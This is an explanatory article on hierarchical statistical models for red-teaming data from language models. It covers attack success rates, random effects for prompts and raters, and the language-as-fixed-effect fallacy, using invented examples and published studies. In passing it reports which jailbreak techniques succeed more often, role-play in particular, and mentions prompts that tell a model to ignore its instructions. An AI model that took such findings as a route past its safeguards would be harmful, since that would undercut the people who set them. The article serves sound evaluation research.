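# Hierarchical statistical models for red-teaming data: prompts, raters and models

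## What red-teaming data look like and how a hierarchical model describes them

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. With a large language model, the attackers write prompts meant to elicit output that the model should refuse to produce, such as instructions for a crime or disinformation. A prompt that gets past the model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. A person or a program judges from each response whether the attack worked. The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produced the unwanted output.

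That single percentage is computed from a table of labels that fall into overlapping groups. The same prompts go to several models, and the same few raters may label thousands of responses. Prompts also come in families, because a red team that finds one weakness tends to write variations on it. Labels that share a prompt or a rater resemble one another, so a thousand of them can hold far less information than a thousand independent trials. Hierarchical models, also known as multilevel or mixed-effects models, are regressions that account for this grouping. Psychologists and ecologists have used them for years, and evaluators of language models adopted them more recently. An analyst who uses these models must decide whether to treat the prompts, scenarios and raters in a test as samples from something larger or as a fixed set, and evaluators disagree about that choice.

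### One row of data

Each row of the table records one judgement. Here are four rows from an invented red-teaming exercise:

| Model | Scenario | Prompt | Response | Rater | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7-03 | 2 | R1 | 1 |
| A | 7 | 7-03 | 2 | R2 | 1 |
| A | 7 | 7-03 | 2 | R3 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 7-03 | 1 | R1 | 0 |

The scenario is the harmful aim behind the attack, for instance getting help with a forged prescription, and the prompt is one particular attempt at it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply with it on the next. The response column numbers the tries. A rater is any source of labels, whether a person or a judge, which is a program or language model that assigns labels. The label is 1 if the rater counts the attack as a success. In the extract, two raters counted model A's second response to prompt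 7-03 as a success and the third did not.

Every column reflects a decision that the finished table doesn't show. "Model" may mean more than the language model. For tests of AI agents, material from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats the model and its scaffold (the surrounding software that lets it use tools and recover from errors) as one subject, because the scaffold contributes a good part of the performance. The label needs a threshold, and the success rate needs a unit, which can be labels, responses or prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts responses. It submits each prompt in its original form and again in an attacked form, and defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the proportion of attacked responses that its evaluator classifies as violating. It allows this rate to be aggregated by attack, hazard, system or original prompt.

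One real dataset with human raters comes from *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), which tested four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni) on 363 adversarial prompts. Each prompt had a text-only version and a version with an image, in both US English and Mexican Spanish, which gave 2,904 responses per language. Nine native speakers of each language rated every response in that language for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, so the table has 52,272 rows, one per rating. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, so a rating of mildly harmful adds as much to the attack success rate as a rating of extremely harmful.

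### Crossed and nested designs

A factor is a column in the data, such as "prompt", and its levels are the individual prompts. Two factors are crossed when every level of one is paired with every level of the other. One factor is nested in another when each of its levels belongs to a single level of the other. In the study by Ford and colleagues, models and prompts are crossed, because all four models got all 363 prompts. Prompts are nested in harm categories, because each prompt belongs to just one of the three categories, and raters are nested in language panels, because each rater belongs to just one panel.

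Whether factors are nested or crossed depends on how the data were collected, and the analyst has to specify the model to match. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* illustrates this with birds breeding in woodlands. Females that never leave their woodland are nested within it, while years are crossed with woodlands if the researcher returns to every woodland every year.

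Crossing raters with models makes comparisons between models cleaner. If the same nine people rate all four models, a strict rater is strict with all of them, and subtracting one model's rate from another's removes most of the effect of that strictness. The comparison between languages in the bilingual study lacks this advantage because a different group of nine people rated each language. Ford and colleagues matched the two panels by age and gender. They also point out that a panel with generally lower standards would shift all the models in the same direction, whereas Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. This argument reasonably answers the concern that one panel was more lenient overall, but it is weaker against the possibility that the panels differ over particular kinds of content.

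Most benchmarks have more layers than this. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe repeated attempts within test items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains, with several models tested on all of the items. Many tables are also incomplete. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) analysed safety data in which 60 to 104 people rated each of 1,340 adversarial conversations with a chatbot, but no conversation went to every rater. A hierarchical model can still separate the effects of raters from those of conversations, provided that the conversations share enough raters.

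### Fixed effects, random effects and exchangeability

A fixed effect is one that the analyst estimates only for the levels tested, with no claim about others. A random effect is one that the analyst treats as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal distribution centred on zero, whose width the analyst then estimates. That width allows the analyst to draw conclusions about levels that nobody tested. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on human reasoning, gives the standard reason for using random effects: researchers who study how people handle syllogisms rarely care about only the syllogisms in the experiment, so they treat the syllogisms as random, just like the participants.

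Evaluators tend to treat prompts as random and models as fixed. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this makes sense because researchers pick models deliberately and seldom want to generalise to some population of models, while they do want to know about prompts they might have written instead. Ford and colleagues make the same split and also treat raters as random. In one worked example, however, Luettgau and colleagues treat even the two language models being compared as draws from a common distribution.

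Every random effect relies on the assumption that its levels are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes them and their labels could be swapped without losing information. This is often false for red-teaming prompts, because a prompt's technique helps predict whether it will succeed. Ford and colleagues found that, compared with prompts that add noise or distractions, prompts built on role-play had about three times the odds of success, and prompts that openly tell the language model to ignore its instructions had less than half the odds. The statistical model should therefore include technique as a separate term, as theirs did. Prompts then only have to be exchangeable with others that use the same technique, which is a much more plausible assumption.

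A scenario term works in the same way for families of prompts. When nobody has recorded the families, they can be inferred by grouping prompts with similar meanings, as Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) did with a language-embedding model in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. On the attack sets they tested, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their method assumes that all prompts in a group have the same chance of success. This assumption seems too strong where changing one phrase turns a refusal into compliance, and they suggest relaxing it in future work.

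### The model, term by term

With a yes-or-no label, the usual tool is a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression for such outcomes that contains both fixed and random effects. For the table above, a basic version is:

**logit P(success) = model effect + scenario + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + rater**

P, on the left, is the probability that a given rater labels a given response a success. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). It maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the terms on the right can add up to any number and still give a valid probability. A probability of 12% has a logit of about −1.99, and one of 9% has a logit of about −2.31. The difference of 0.32 means that the odds are 1.38 times as high at 12% as at 9%.

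The model effect is the fixed part. It gives each language model one number, its log-odds of failing on the median prompt as judged by the median rater. This differs from the ASR because, when prompts vary a lot, the ones that succeed most often pull the average up. If a model has a 5% chance of failing on the median prompt and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1.74 on the logit scale, its average failure rate is about 12%.

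The figure of 1.74 comes from the attack-success model of Ford and colleagues. If the median prompt succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation more effective succeeds about 39% of the time, and one a standard deviation less effective about 2%. Prompts vary less in some other sets. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, reports prompt standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.64 in two experiments. At 0.76, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 5% to 19%.

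The scenario term raises or lowers the log-odds of success for every prompt with the same harmful aim, and the prompt term adds each prompt's remaining individual effect. Both terms affect all the models equally. The rater term represents how strict each rater is, since some raters count a vague half-answer as a success and others don't.

The interaction between model and prompt accounts for prompts that work on one model but fail on another, which the other terms cannot do. It matters especially when two models are compared on the same prompts, because the comparison removes the prompts' shared difficulty but not the interaction. Many published analyses omit it. Ford and colleagues include random terms only for prompt and rater, which assumes that a prompt shifts the log-odds of all four models by the same amount after adjusting for modality, language and the other fixed terms. They estimate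 that Qwen Omni's odds of failure are 6.8 times those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 95% interval from 6.3 to 7.4 that is narrow partly because of this assumption.

To estimate the interaction between prompt and model, the red team has to send each prompt to each model more than once. Barr (2013) explains in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* that with a single observation for each combination, nobody can tell a true interaction from random error. If model A fails once on prompt 7-03 and model B doesn't, the prompt may exploit a weakness in A, or A may have failed by chance. Adding raters doesn't help, because nine people who read one response are all rating the same sample of the model's output.

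If the table includes repeated responses, the equation can include a term for each response. It can also include interactions of model with scenario and of model with rater, in case a scenario exploits one model's weaknesses or a rater is harder on one model's style. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated a response term, which it calls generation variance, and found that on a test of conversational ability this variance was smaller for more capable models, which gave more consistent answers.

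### A running example

Suppose a red team compares two models, A and B. It writes 10 prompts for each of 20 scenarios. Each model answers each of the 200 prompts 5 times, and the same 3 raters label every response, which gives 1,000 responses and 3,000 labels per model. The ASR here is the share of labels that mark a success, which is 12% for A and 9% for B. These numbers and the variance components in the next table are invented. A variance component is the part of the total variation that comes from one source.

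| Source | Variance | Share of total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.006 | 6% | Some harmful aims succeed more often than others, on both models |
| Prompt | 0.020 | 21% | Within a scenario, some prompts work better than others, on both models |
| Model-by-scenario | 0.003 | 3% | A scenario works better on one model than on the other |
| Model-by-prompt | 0.010 | 11% | A single prompt works better on one model than on the other |
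| Repeated response | 0.035 | 37% | The same model answers the same prompt differently on another try |
| Rater | 0.001 | 1% | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Model-by-rater | 0.0003 | 0.3% | A rater is stricter with one model than with the other |
| Remainder | 0.0187 | 20% | What is left, mostly raters who disagree about a particular response |

These variances are on the probability scale, whereas a GLMM would give them on the logit scale. Using the probability scale keeps the arithmetic simple because the parts add up to 0.094, which is about the variance of any yes-or-no outcome that happens 10 or 11% of the time. It is less realistic, since the spread of a probability depends on its average and a rate near zero cannot fall much further. How much this matters varies by dataset. Messing fitted a model on the probability scale to results from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test,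 and then refitted it with a logit. Both times, the questions accounted for slightly over 70% of the variation.

The normal distribution is a simplification too. Luettgau and colleagues found that on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, models mostly either passed a given task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt, so they used a different distribution. Attack prompts could easily behave the same way.

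Two tests with the same average can differ in how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is between repeated responses to the same prompt. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On one set, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and the questions differed a lot from each other. On the other, the models were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less. In red-teaming, the first pattern would mean that a handful of prompts work almost every time, and the second that many prompts work occasionally. Either could produce an ASR of 12%, but a developer would probably respond to them differently.

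The variance components also determine how strongly the labels are correlated. Two raters' labels on the same response share every component except the rater terms and the remainder. The shared components make up 0.074 of the total variance of 0.094, which gives a correlation of about 0.79, so the second and third labels on a response add little information. Labels on two separate responses by one model to the same prompt still have a correlation of about 0.41.

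### Partial pooling

Once the model has a variance for prompts, it can improve the estimate for any single prompt. Take a scenario in which model A fails 20% of the time on average, and a prompt in that scenario that succeeded in 3 of its 5 tries, with all raters in agreement. The raw rate is 60%. Five tries are few, however, and some of that 60% is probably luck. At the other extreme, one could ignore the prompt's own record and assign it the scenario's 20%. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

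**weight on the prompt's own rate = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + noise variance)**

The prompts of one scenario differ, for one model, by 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.030. The noise in a rate based on 5 responses with 3 labels each is 0.035/5 + 0.0187/15, or about 0.008. The weight comes to 0.78 and the estimate to 51%. Had the red team tried the prompt only once and succeeded, the raw rate would be 100%, the weight would fall to 0.42 and the estimate would be 54%. A noisy figure moves a long way towards the group mean and a solid one hardly moves. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage. (A real GLMM does the calculation on the logit scale and estimates the scenario's mean at the same time, so its answers would differ somewhat.)

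*Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, another guide for ecologists, explains that treating a factor as fixed gives the same estimates as treating it as random with an infinite variance. The weight on each level's own data is then 1, so no estimate is pulled toward the overall mean. The choice between fixed and random effects therefore changes the estimates for individual prompts as well as the error bars.

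A hierarchical model can also change the overall score. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning items. Their hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domain scores. A red team that wrote 80 prompts about fraud and 10 about weapons would also have to decide how much each topic should count, because no statistical formula can determine that.

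### The naive standard error

Back to models A and B and the 3 points between them. The simplest analysis treats all 6,000 labels as independent. The variance of each rate is then P(1 − P)/3,000, and the standard error of the difference is:

**√(0.12 × 0.88 / 3,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0079**

The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. The difference is nearly four standard errors, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.5 points, so by this calculation B is clearly the safer model.

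The formula uses only the number 3,000 from the design. It would give the same answer for 3,000 unrelated prompts with one label each and for a single prompt sent 1,000 times to each model, with three raters labelling each response, although we would learn almost nothing about other attacks from the second test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists this error, pseudoreplication, among the common failures in research on language models.

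*Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) describes an older version of this problem, a factory experiment with four treatments, each run on five machines with six measurements per machine. One can average a treatment's 30 measurements directly, or average each machine's measurements first and then average the five means. Both methods give the same number, but the first leads to a standard error based on 29 degrees of freedom and the second to one based on 4. If machines differ at all, the second is right. Prompts correspond to machines here, except that both models are tested on the same prompts, so the prompts' shared difficulty cancels in the comparison and only interactions between prompts and models cause the problem.

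The standard error should be larger than 0.8 points, and how much larger depends on which prompts the comparison is meant to cover. The 3-point difference might describe only these 200 prompts, or it might be an estimate for the prompts that this red team, or another one, would write next month. NIST makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks, between accuracy on the test questions and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Gelman would use "fixed" for conclusions about existing levels of a factor and "random" for conclusions about new ones. Statisticians have used both words in several incompatible senses, and in his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* he wondered whether "fixed effect" was a phrase worth fighting over.

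Whatever the terminology, we still have to choose which factors to treat as random, and the answer can differ for each column of the table. The two models were presumably included because someone wants to know about those two in particular. The prompts and scenarios look more like examples of a wider range of attacks, though nobody drew them at random from a list of all possible ones. There are only three raters, too few to show much about how raters in general vary, and they may be the same ones the laboratory will use again.

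## The case for treating prompts, scenarios and raters as samples

Suppose the laboratory that ran this test writes in its report that model B resists jailbreaks better than model A. Readers will take that sentence to cover attacks that nobody has written yet, because the people who attack a deployed model won't limit themselves to 200 prompts from one red team. The case for random effects begins with this gap between the claim and the data. It has three steps:

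1. The claim concerns more prompts than the ones in the test.
2. Other prompts, from an equally good red team with the same instructions, would have given somewhat different success rates.
3. An error bar should reflect everything about the test that could reasonably have come out differently, so it has to include the choice of prompts.

Anyone who accepts claims 1 and 2 will find it hard to reject claim 3. Opponents mostly dispute claim 1, because a laboratory may want to know specifically about a fixed set of attacks, or they doubt that anyone can say what population the prompts are sampled from.

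The same argument applies to scenarios and raters, though its strength varies. It is strong for a laboratory that hired three people through a contractor, since the laboratory would hardly say that its claim is about those three. It is weaker for a laboratory that always uses the same automated judge, which can reasonably say that its results concern that judge's verdicts.

One objection to treating prompts as a sample is that they weren't drawn at random. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, answer the same objection about psychology experiments. Psychologists don't draw their participants at random from the whole population either, yet they all treat participants as a sample. In their view, a random effect requires only that the researcher could have chosen other people or pictures and wants the conclusion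 to hold for those too. It seems right that participants and stimuli should be treated consistently, but this doesn't settle how far one can generalize from a convenience sample. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that this literature tacitly assumes any set of stimuli is representative.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had this argument sixty years ago. Edmund Coleman observed in 1964 that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the words in the experiment. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his thought experiment. Two researchers test whether people handle nouns better than verbs, for instance whether they spell them more accurately. There is actually no difference. Each researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random and gives the same words to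 all her participants. One finds that people do significantly better on nouns, and the other finds the reverse.

Both findings are correct for the words on the two lists. One list happened to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs, and with enough participants even a small chance difference between the lists becomes statistically significant. The mistake was to generalize to all nouns and verbs. Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973 and proposed a test that treats both words and participants as samples.

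Red-teaming data have the same structure. Prompts correspond to the words, and repeated responses correspond roughly to the participants, because researchers can easily collect more of them. Collecting more responses makes the fallacy worse. Frossard and Renaud imagine many laboratories that each choose some pictures of houses and landscapes and time how quickly people recognise the landscapes. Each laboratory then tests whether reaction times differ between pictures with an odd and an even file size in bytes. With enough participants, and an analysis that ignores the sampling of pictures, almost every laboratory would find a significant effect of file size, and half of them would find it in the opposite direction from the other half.

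The errors can be large with realistic numbers too. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), Forster and Dickinson simulated the simpler tests that some researchers used in place of Clark's. In extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times the nominal rate, so 5% became 50% or more. But when words differed little from one another, the tests that allowed for both sources of variation were very conservative, so they would miss real differences.

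Psycholinguists adopted random effects for words decades ago, but other fields were slower. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) pointed out that researchers routinely show participants photographs of a few Black and White people and draw conclusions about responses to the two groups. They recommended mixed models with crossed random effects for participants and stimuli. Evaluators now fit the same kind of model to prompts and raters.

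Brain imaging studies had the same problem. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reviewed 100 experiments and judged that 63 used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond them. In most of the datasets they reanalysed, the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%. Their simulations showed more inflation with more participants and fewer stimuli. With moderate variation between stimuli, adding a random effect for stimuli reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% when 16 participants saw 64 stimuli, and by 67% when 64 participants saw 16 stimuli. The standard method is correct if every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli.

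Tal Yarkoni took the argument further in *The generalizability crisis* (2020), arguing that a verbal claim and the statistical model behind it should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in psychology they often don't. Researchers clearly intend to generalise over stimuli, tasks and research sites, but few include random effects for tasks and sites. In red-teaming, the red team is the counterpart of a research site. Another team might favour entirely different techniques, and a test with a single team can't measure how much that affects the results.

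### An application to GPT-4

Ball and colleagues studied the fallacy in tests of language models in 2024, using tasks whose answers a program can check. In the simplest task, they gave GPT-4 a random list made up of two repeated words, such as "mango" and "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. Other tasks included sorting numbers, finding a median and multiplying. They generally ran 500 trials of each condition, collecting about 37,000 responses in total.

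Each trial had a freshly generated list, so the results do generalise to other lists of the same kind. The wording of the question and the pair of words were fixed, however. These are the results for lists of 20 items:

| Version of the task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question first, then a list of mangoes and peaches in equal proportions | 48.2% |
| The same, with the list before the question | 76.2% |
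| Question first, with "airedale" and "aspidistra" as the two words | 29.6% |
| Question first, with mangoes making up about 70% of the list | 30.8% |

The usual formula gives the first result a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Someone who had tried only that version might have reported that GPT-4 counts a 20-item list correctly 44% to 53% of the time, but the results for the other three versions all fall well outside that range.

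Whether accuracy would rise or fall was hard to predict. When Ball and colleagues attached a person's name to each of 21 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy at sorting them fell from 88% to 15%, but its accuracy at finding the median rose from 36% to 66%. They conclude that intuitions about which changes shouldn't matter to a person are a poor guide to which changes don't matter to a language model.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the researchers asked for direct answers without intermediate reasoning, so these figures don't show how well current models count. More important for this argument, the researchers chose the variations by hand, and two wordings are enough to establish that wording matters but not how much accuracy varies across wordings in general. They suggest generating many rewordings automatically and estimating that variance. A random effect for prompts does essentially the same estimation.

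### The variance of a difference between two models

Comparing two models on the same prompts removes part of the problem. To see which part, write each label in the running example as a sum:

**label = model's average + scenario + prompt + rater + model-by-scenario + model-by-prompt + model-by-rater + response + remainder**

The 3-point difference is the average of model A's 3,000 labels minus the average of model B's. The effect of prompt 7-03 raises or lowers both averages by the same amount, so it cancels in the subtraction. The scenario and rater effects cancel for the same reason.

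The interactions remain, because each of them belongs to one model. Model A has 200 model-by-prompt effects, one for each prompt, and their average has a variance of 0.010/200. B has its own 200, with the same variance. If the two sets are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Applying the same reasoning to the other terms gives:

**variance of the difference = 2 × (model-by-scenario/20 + model-by-prompt/200 + model-by-rater/3 + response/1,000 + remainder/3,000)**

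The formula divides each component by the number of separate draws of it in one model's average. The crossed design keeps the prompt component out of the formula, even though at 0.020 it is twice as large as the model-by-prompt component. If the red team had tested A and B on separate sets of 20 scenarios, with the same raters, the standard error for a claim about new scenarios would be 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for shared scenarios and prompts.

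Collecting more responses per prompt can't solve the problem, because it increases only the last two denominators in the formula. Suppose the claim covers new prompts in the same 20 scenarios, as judged by the same raters. With 5 responses per prompt, the standard error is 1.35 points. With 50, which requires ten times as many labels, it falls to 1.04, and no number of responses would bring it below 1. Sending 1,000 different prompts once each would reduce it to 1.01 with no more labels than the original test.

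Ball and colleagues' data contain a large interaction of this kind. They repeated the counting task on three other models. On lists of 15 items with the question first, one of these models scored 61.8% and GPT-4 scored 61.2%. With the list first, the same model scored 55.6% and GPT-4 scored 88.6%. Five hundred more trials with the question first would not have revealed this difference.

A GLMM accounts for the interaction only if the analyst includes it. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark built on mass-casualty simulations, included it by letting the difference between models vary from question to question. Every model answered each question nine times, under three prompts and three variations of syntax. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a simpler model to analyze accuracy and consistency across conditions such as search. That model gave each prompt a random intercept but,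 like the analysis by Ford and colleagues, included no interaction between prompt and condition, so its intervals may be too narrow for claims about new prompts.

### The running example at four scopes

If the claim covers only the 200 prompts and 3 raters in the test, the interactions are part of what the laboratory wants to measure. Their terms in the formula belong in the standard error of the 3-point difference only if the claim extends to new prompts, scenarios or raters.

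| What the claim covers | Variance added (squared points) | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 200 prompts and these 3 raters | 0.82 | 0.9 | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| New prompts in the same scenarios, same raters | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| New scenarios as well, same raters | 3.00 | 2.2 | −1.3 to 7.3 |
| New scenarios and new raters | 2.00 | 2.6 | −2.1 to 8.1 |

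Each row includes the variance from the rows above it. Even the smallest standard error is slightly larger than the naive 0.8, because the naive formula treats three labels on one response as independent observations.

The laboratory can conclude from these data that B did better on this test and, with less confidence, that B would probably do better on further prompts for the same 20 harmful aims. It can't conclude that B is safer against new harmful aims, because that interval extends past zero to a small advantage for A. Every row uses the same data and has the same 3-point estimate.

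A component's share of the variation in single labels is a poor guide to how much it contributes to the variance in the last row. The model-by-rater component made up 0.3% of the variation in labels but contributes 29% of the variance in the last row, because there are only three raters to average over. Repeated responses made up 37% of the variation in labels but contribute about 10% of the variance in that row. The table also treats the model-by-rater component as known, although three raters are too few to estimate it precisely, so a real interval in the last row should be wider.

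Suppose that A and B were equally safe across all scenarios of this kind, and that many red teams each tested them with 20 scenarios of their own. If every team committed the fallacy and used the standard error of 0.9, about 42% of them would report a significant difference, half favouring A and half favouring B. With 50 responses per prompt instead of 5, about 78% would.

Writing more scenarios makes an estimate for new scenarios more precise. With 100 scenarios, 10 prompts in each and one response per prompt, the standard error falls from 2.2 to about 1.3, while the number of responses to label stays the same. However, thinking of 80 more distinct harmful aims takes much more human work than resending an old prompt.

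### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the narrow scope "benchmark accuracy", meaning accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and the broad scope "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy across all potential questions similar to those in the set. Keller and colleagues let evaluators choose between the two but want them to state their choice.

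The report compares three ways of estimating both quantities, using simulations and results from 22 language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The first is a simple average, with its uncertainty calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the results across questions by the square root of the number of questions. The second, which the report calls regression-free, also uses averages, but it uses several trials of each question and calculates the uncertainty to suit the chosen kind of accuracy. The third is a GLMM.

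On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, but the widths of their 95% intervals differed:

| Quantity | Widest interval | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple average | – | Regression-free |
| Generalized accuracy | Simple average | Regression-free | GLMM |

For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gives intervals that are much too wide because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty, even though the questions are fixed and the claim is only about them. Similarly, in the running example, the simple average over prompts gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for model A alone, but the standard error for a claim about only those 200 prompts and 3 raters is 0.64. Evaluators making a narrow claim can therefore commit the opposite error to the fallacy and overstate their uncertainty.

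The simple average is a valid estimate of generalized accuracy, and the other methods give more precise estimates. Running several trials per question reduces the effect of luck on each question's result. The GLMM improves precision further by making more assumptions about the data, but NIST cautions that the model must be well specified. If attack prompts in red-teaming are as all-or-nothing as the agent tasks in GAIA, the GLMM's narrower interval may not be trustworthy. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data, which NIST presents as another advantage of the method.

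Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of questions. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The comparison of A and B shows the same pattern.

NIST's definitions involve a single layer of sampling, from a population of questions to the ones in the benchmark. Red-team prompts usually come in families that share a harmful aim, and ten prompts with the same aim aren't ten independent draws. The standard error from a simple average can therefore be too small, even for the broader claim about the population of questions. For model A, it is 1.5 points, while the standard error for new scenarios is about 2.5. A red team that adopts NIST's terms would have to say whether "similar" questions means new prompts for old aims or new aims as well.

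### HiBayES

*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models these layers directly. In an example with two language models, Luettgau and colleagues give each model an overall performance level on the logit scale. The model's level in each domain, such as coding or reasoning, is drawn from a distribution centred on its overall level, and its level in each subdomain is drawn from a distribution centred on its domain level. The number of correct answers in a subdomain follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

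HiBayES is Bayesian, so the analyst also specifies a prior for each unknown quantity, which is a distribution describing what values seem plausible before the test. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution. Luettgau and colleagues summarise it with the narrowest interval that contains 95% of the probability.

Three evaluations illustrate the framework. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, the intervals were 44% to 49% on coding and 83% to 85% on reasoning. The next evaluation compared that model with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000 (coding), at 47–53% against 34–40%, and on BoolQ (reading), at 80–83% against 75–78%. Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences.

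Neither example has a term for individual items. With one response per item, the binomial distribution already accounts for chance variation in which items a benchmark contains, so the intervals for a single model are reasonable. In the comparison, though, both models answered the same items. The main advantage of this crossed design is that the analysis can remove the item difficulty shared by both models, but it can't do so without an item term.

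The last example is closer to a red-teaming table. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, with 10 repeats of each task and different levels of reasoning effort for two of the models. This time the statistical model had a term for each task. It also drew a separate success rate for every combination of model, task and effort, so it could account for a task suiting one model better than another, much as a model-by-task interaction would. This version predicted the data better than one without the separate rates. Its estimates suggested that more effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 on all but the hard tasks.

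Luettgau and colleagues' most attractive claim is that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where a t-test is unreliable. A single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars, and they expect the method to reduce how much data evaluators need. But none of the three examples tests the claim on so few data points. The first used 8,025 items, and the third used 11,650 observations, although it had only 10 repeats per task.

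Partial pooling makes estimates from small samples more stable, but the stability depends on the prior. In the first two examples, the prior implies that the standard deviation between domains is almost certainly below 0.2 on the logit scale. Claude's coding and reasoning scores were about 1.8 apart on that scale, but there were thousands of items, so the data outweighed the prior. If there had been only 20 coding items and the standard deviation had stayed near 0.1, the partial pooling formula would have given Claude's own coding results a weight of about 5%, and nearly all of the estimate would have come from the overall average. In a safety test, the same prior could hide a domain where a model fails far more often than elsewhere. A red team with little data should choose a wider prior and check how much its conclusions depend on it. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend checking what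 a prior implies before fitting the model.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is harder to defend. They conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but an interval can contain another simply because it is very wide. Suppose 3 of 20 attacks succeed against a new model, giving an interval of roughly 5% to 35%, while a large test of an older model gives 11% to 13%. The rule would count the two as equally safe, although the new model might fail more than twice as often. To support a claim of equivalence, a red team should decide beforehand how large a difference it would tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

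## The case for fixed prompts and for simpler methods

Most objections to random effects rest on one of two views, which people often confuse. The fixed-prompt view is that the laboratory wants to know only about the prompts in the test, so there is nothing to generalize to. This is a position on the purpose of the test, and no data can settle it. The simpler-methods view is that the prompts are a sample, but a short formula or a resampling procedure gives a more trustworthy error bar than a regression with many assumptions. That disagreement is about technique, and an analyst can often try both kinds of analysis and compare the answers.

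### When the prompts are the whole target

Suppose a laboratory keeps a file of 200 attacks that worked on its earlier models and reruns all of them before each release, which software engineers call a regression test. The laboratory wants to know whether these attacks still work, so the 200 prompts are a complete list. The same is true for a company with 50 specific requests that its chatbot must always refuse. If the red team compared models A and B for such a purpose, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be 0.9 points, and widening it to allow for other prompts would obscure the answer.

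Prompts enter a regression test because they succeeded, and some of those successes were luck. In the running example, separate responses to one prompt have a correlation of 0.41, so an attack that succeeded once on model A would succeed on only about half of new tries against the same model. A laboratory therefore needs to rerun the old model too, because comparing the new model with the old successes on file would show a large improvement even if the new model were no better.

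Fixing the prompts also leaves the randomness of the responses. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, build their method around this. They take a fixed set of prompts, send each one n times, and count the r responses that show some behaviour, such as a refusal. Each prompt has its own unknown probability θ of producing that behaviour. The analyst starts with a Beta prior for θ, which is a flexible distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the data update it by simple addition:

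**prior: Beta(α, β) → posterior: Beta(α + r, β + n − r)**

Each prompt's θ is estimated separately, so there is no partial pooling. The analyst can use the separate posteriors to calculate any summary of the whole set, such as the average θ, the lowest θ, or the number of prompts with θ above some threshold.

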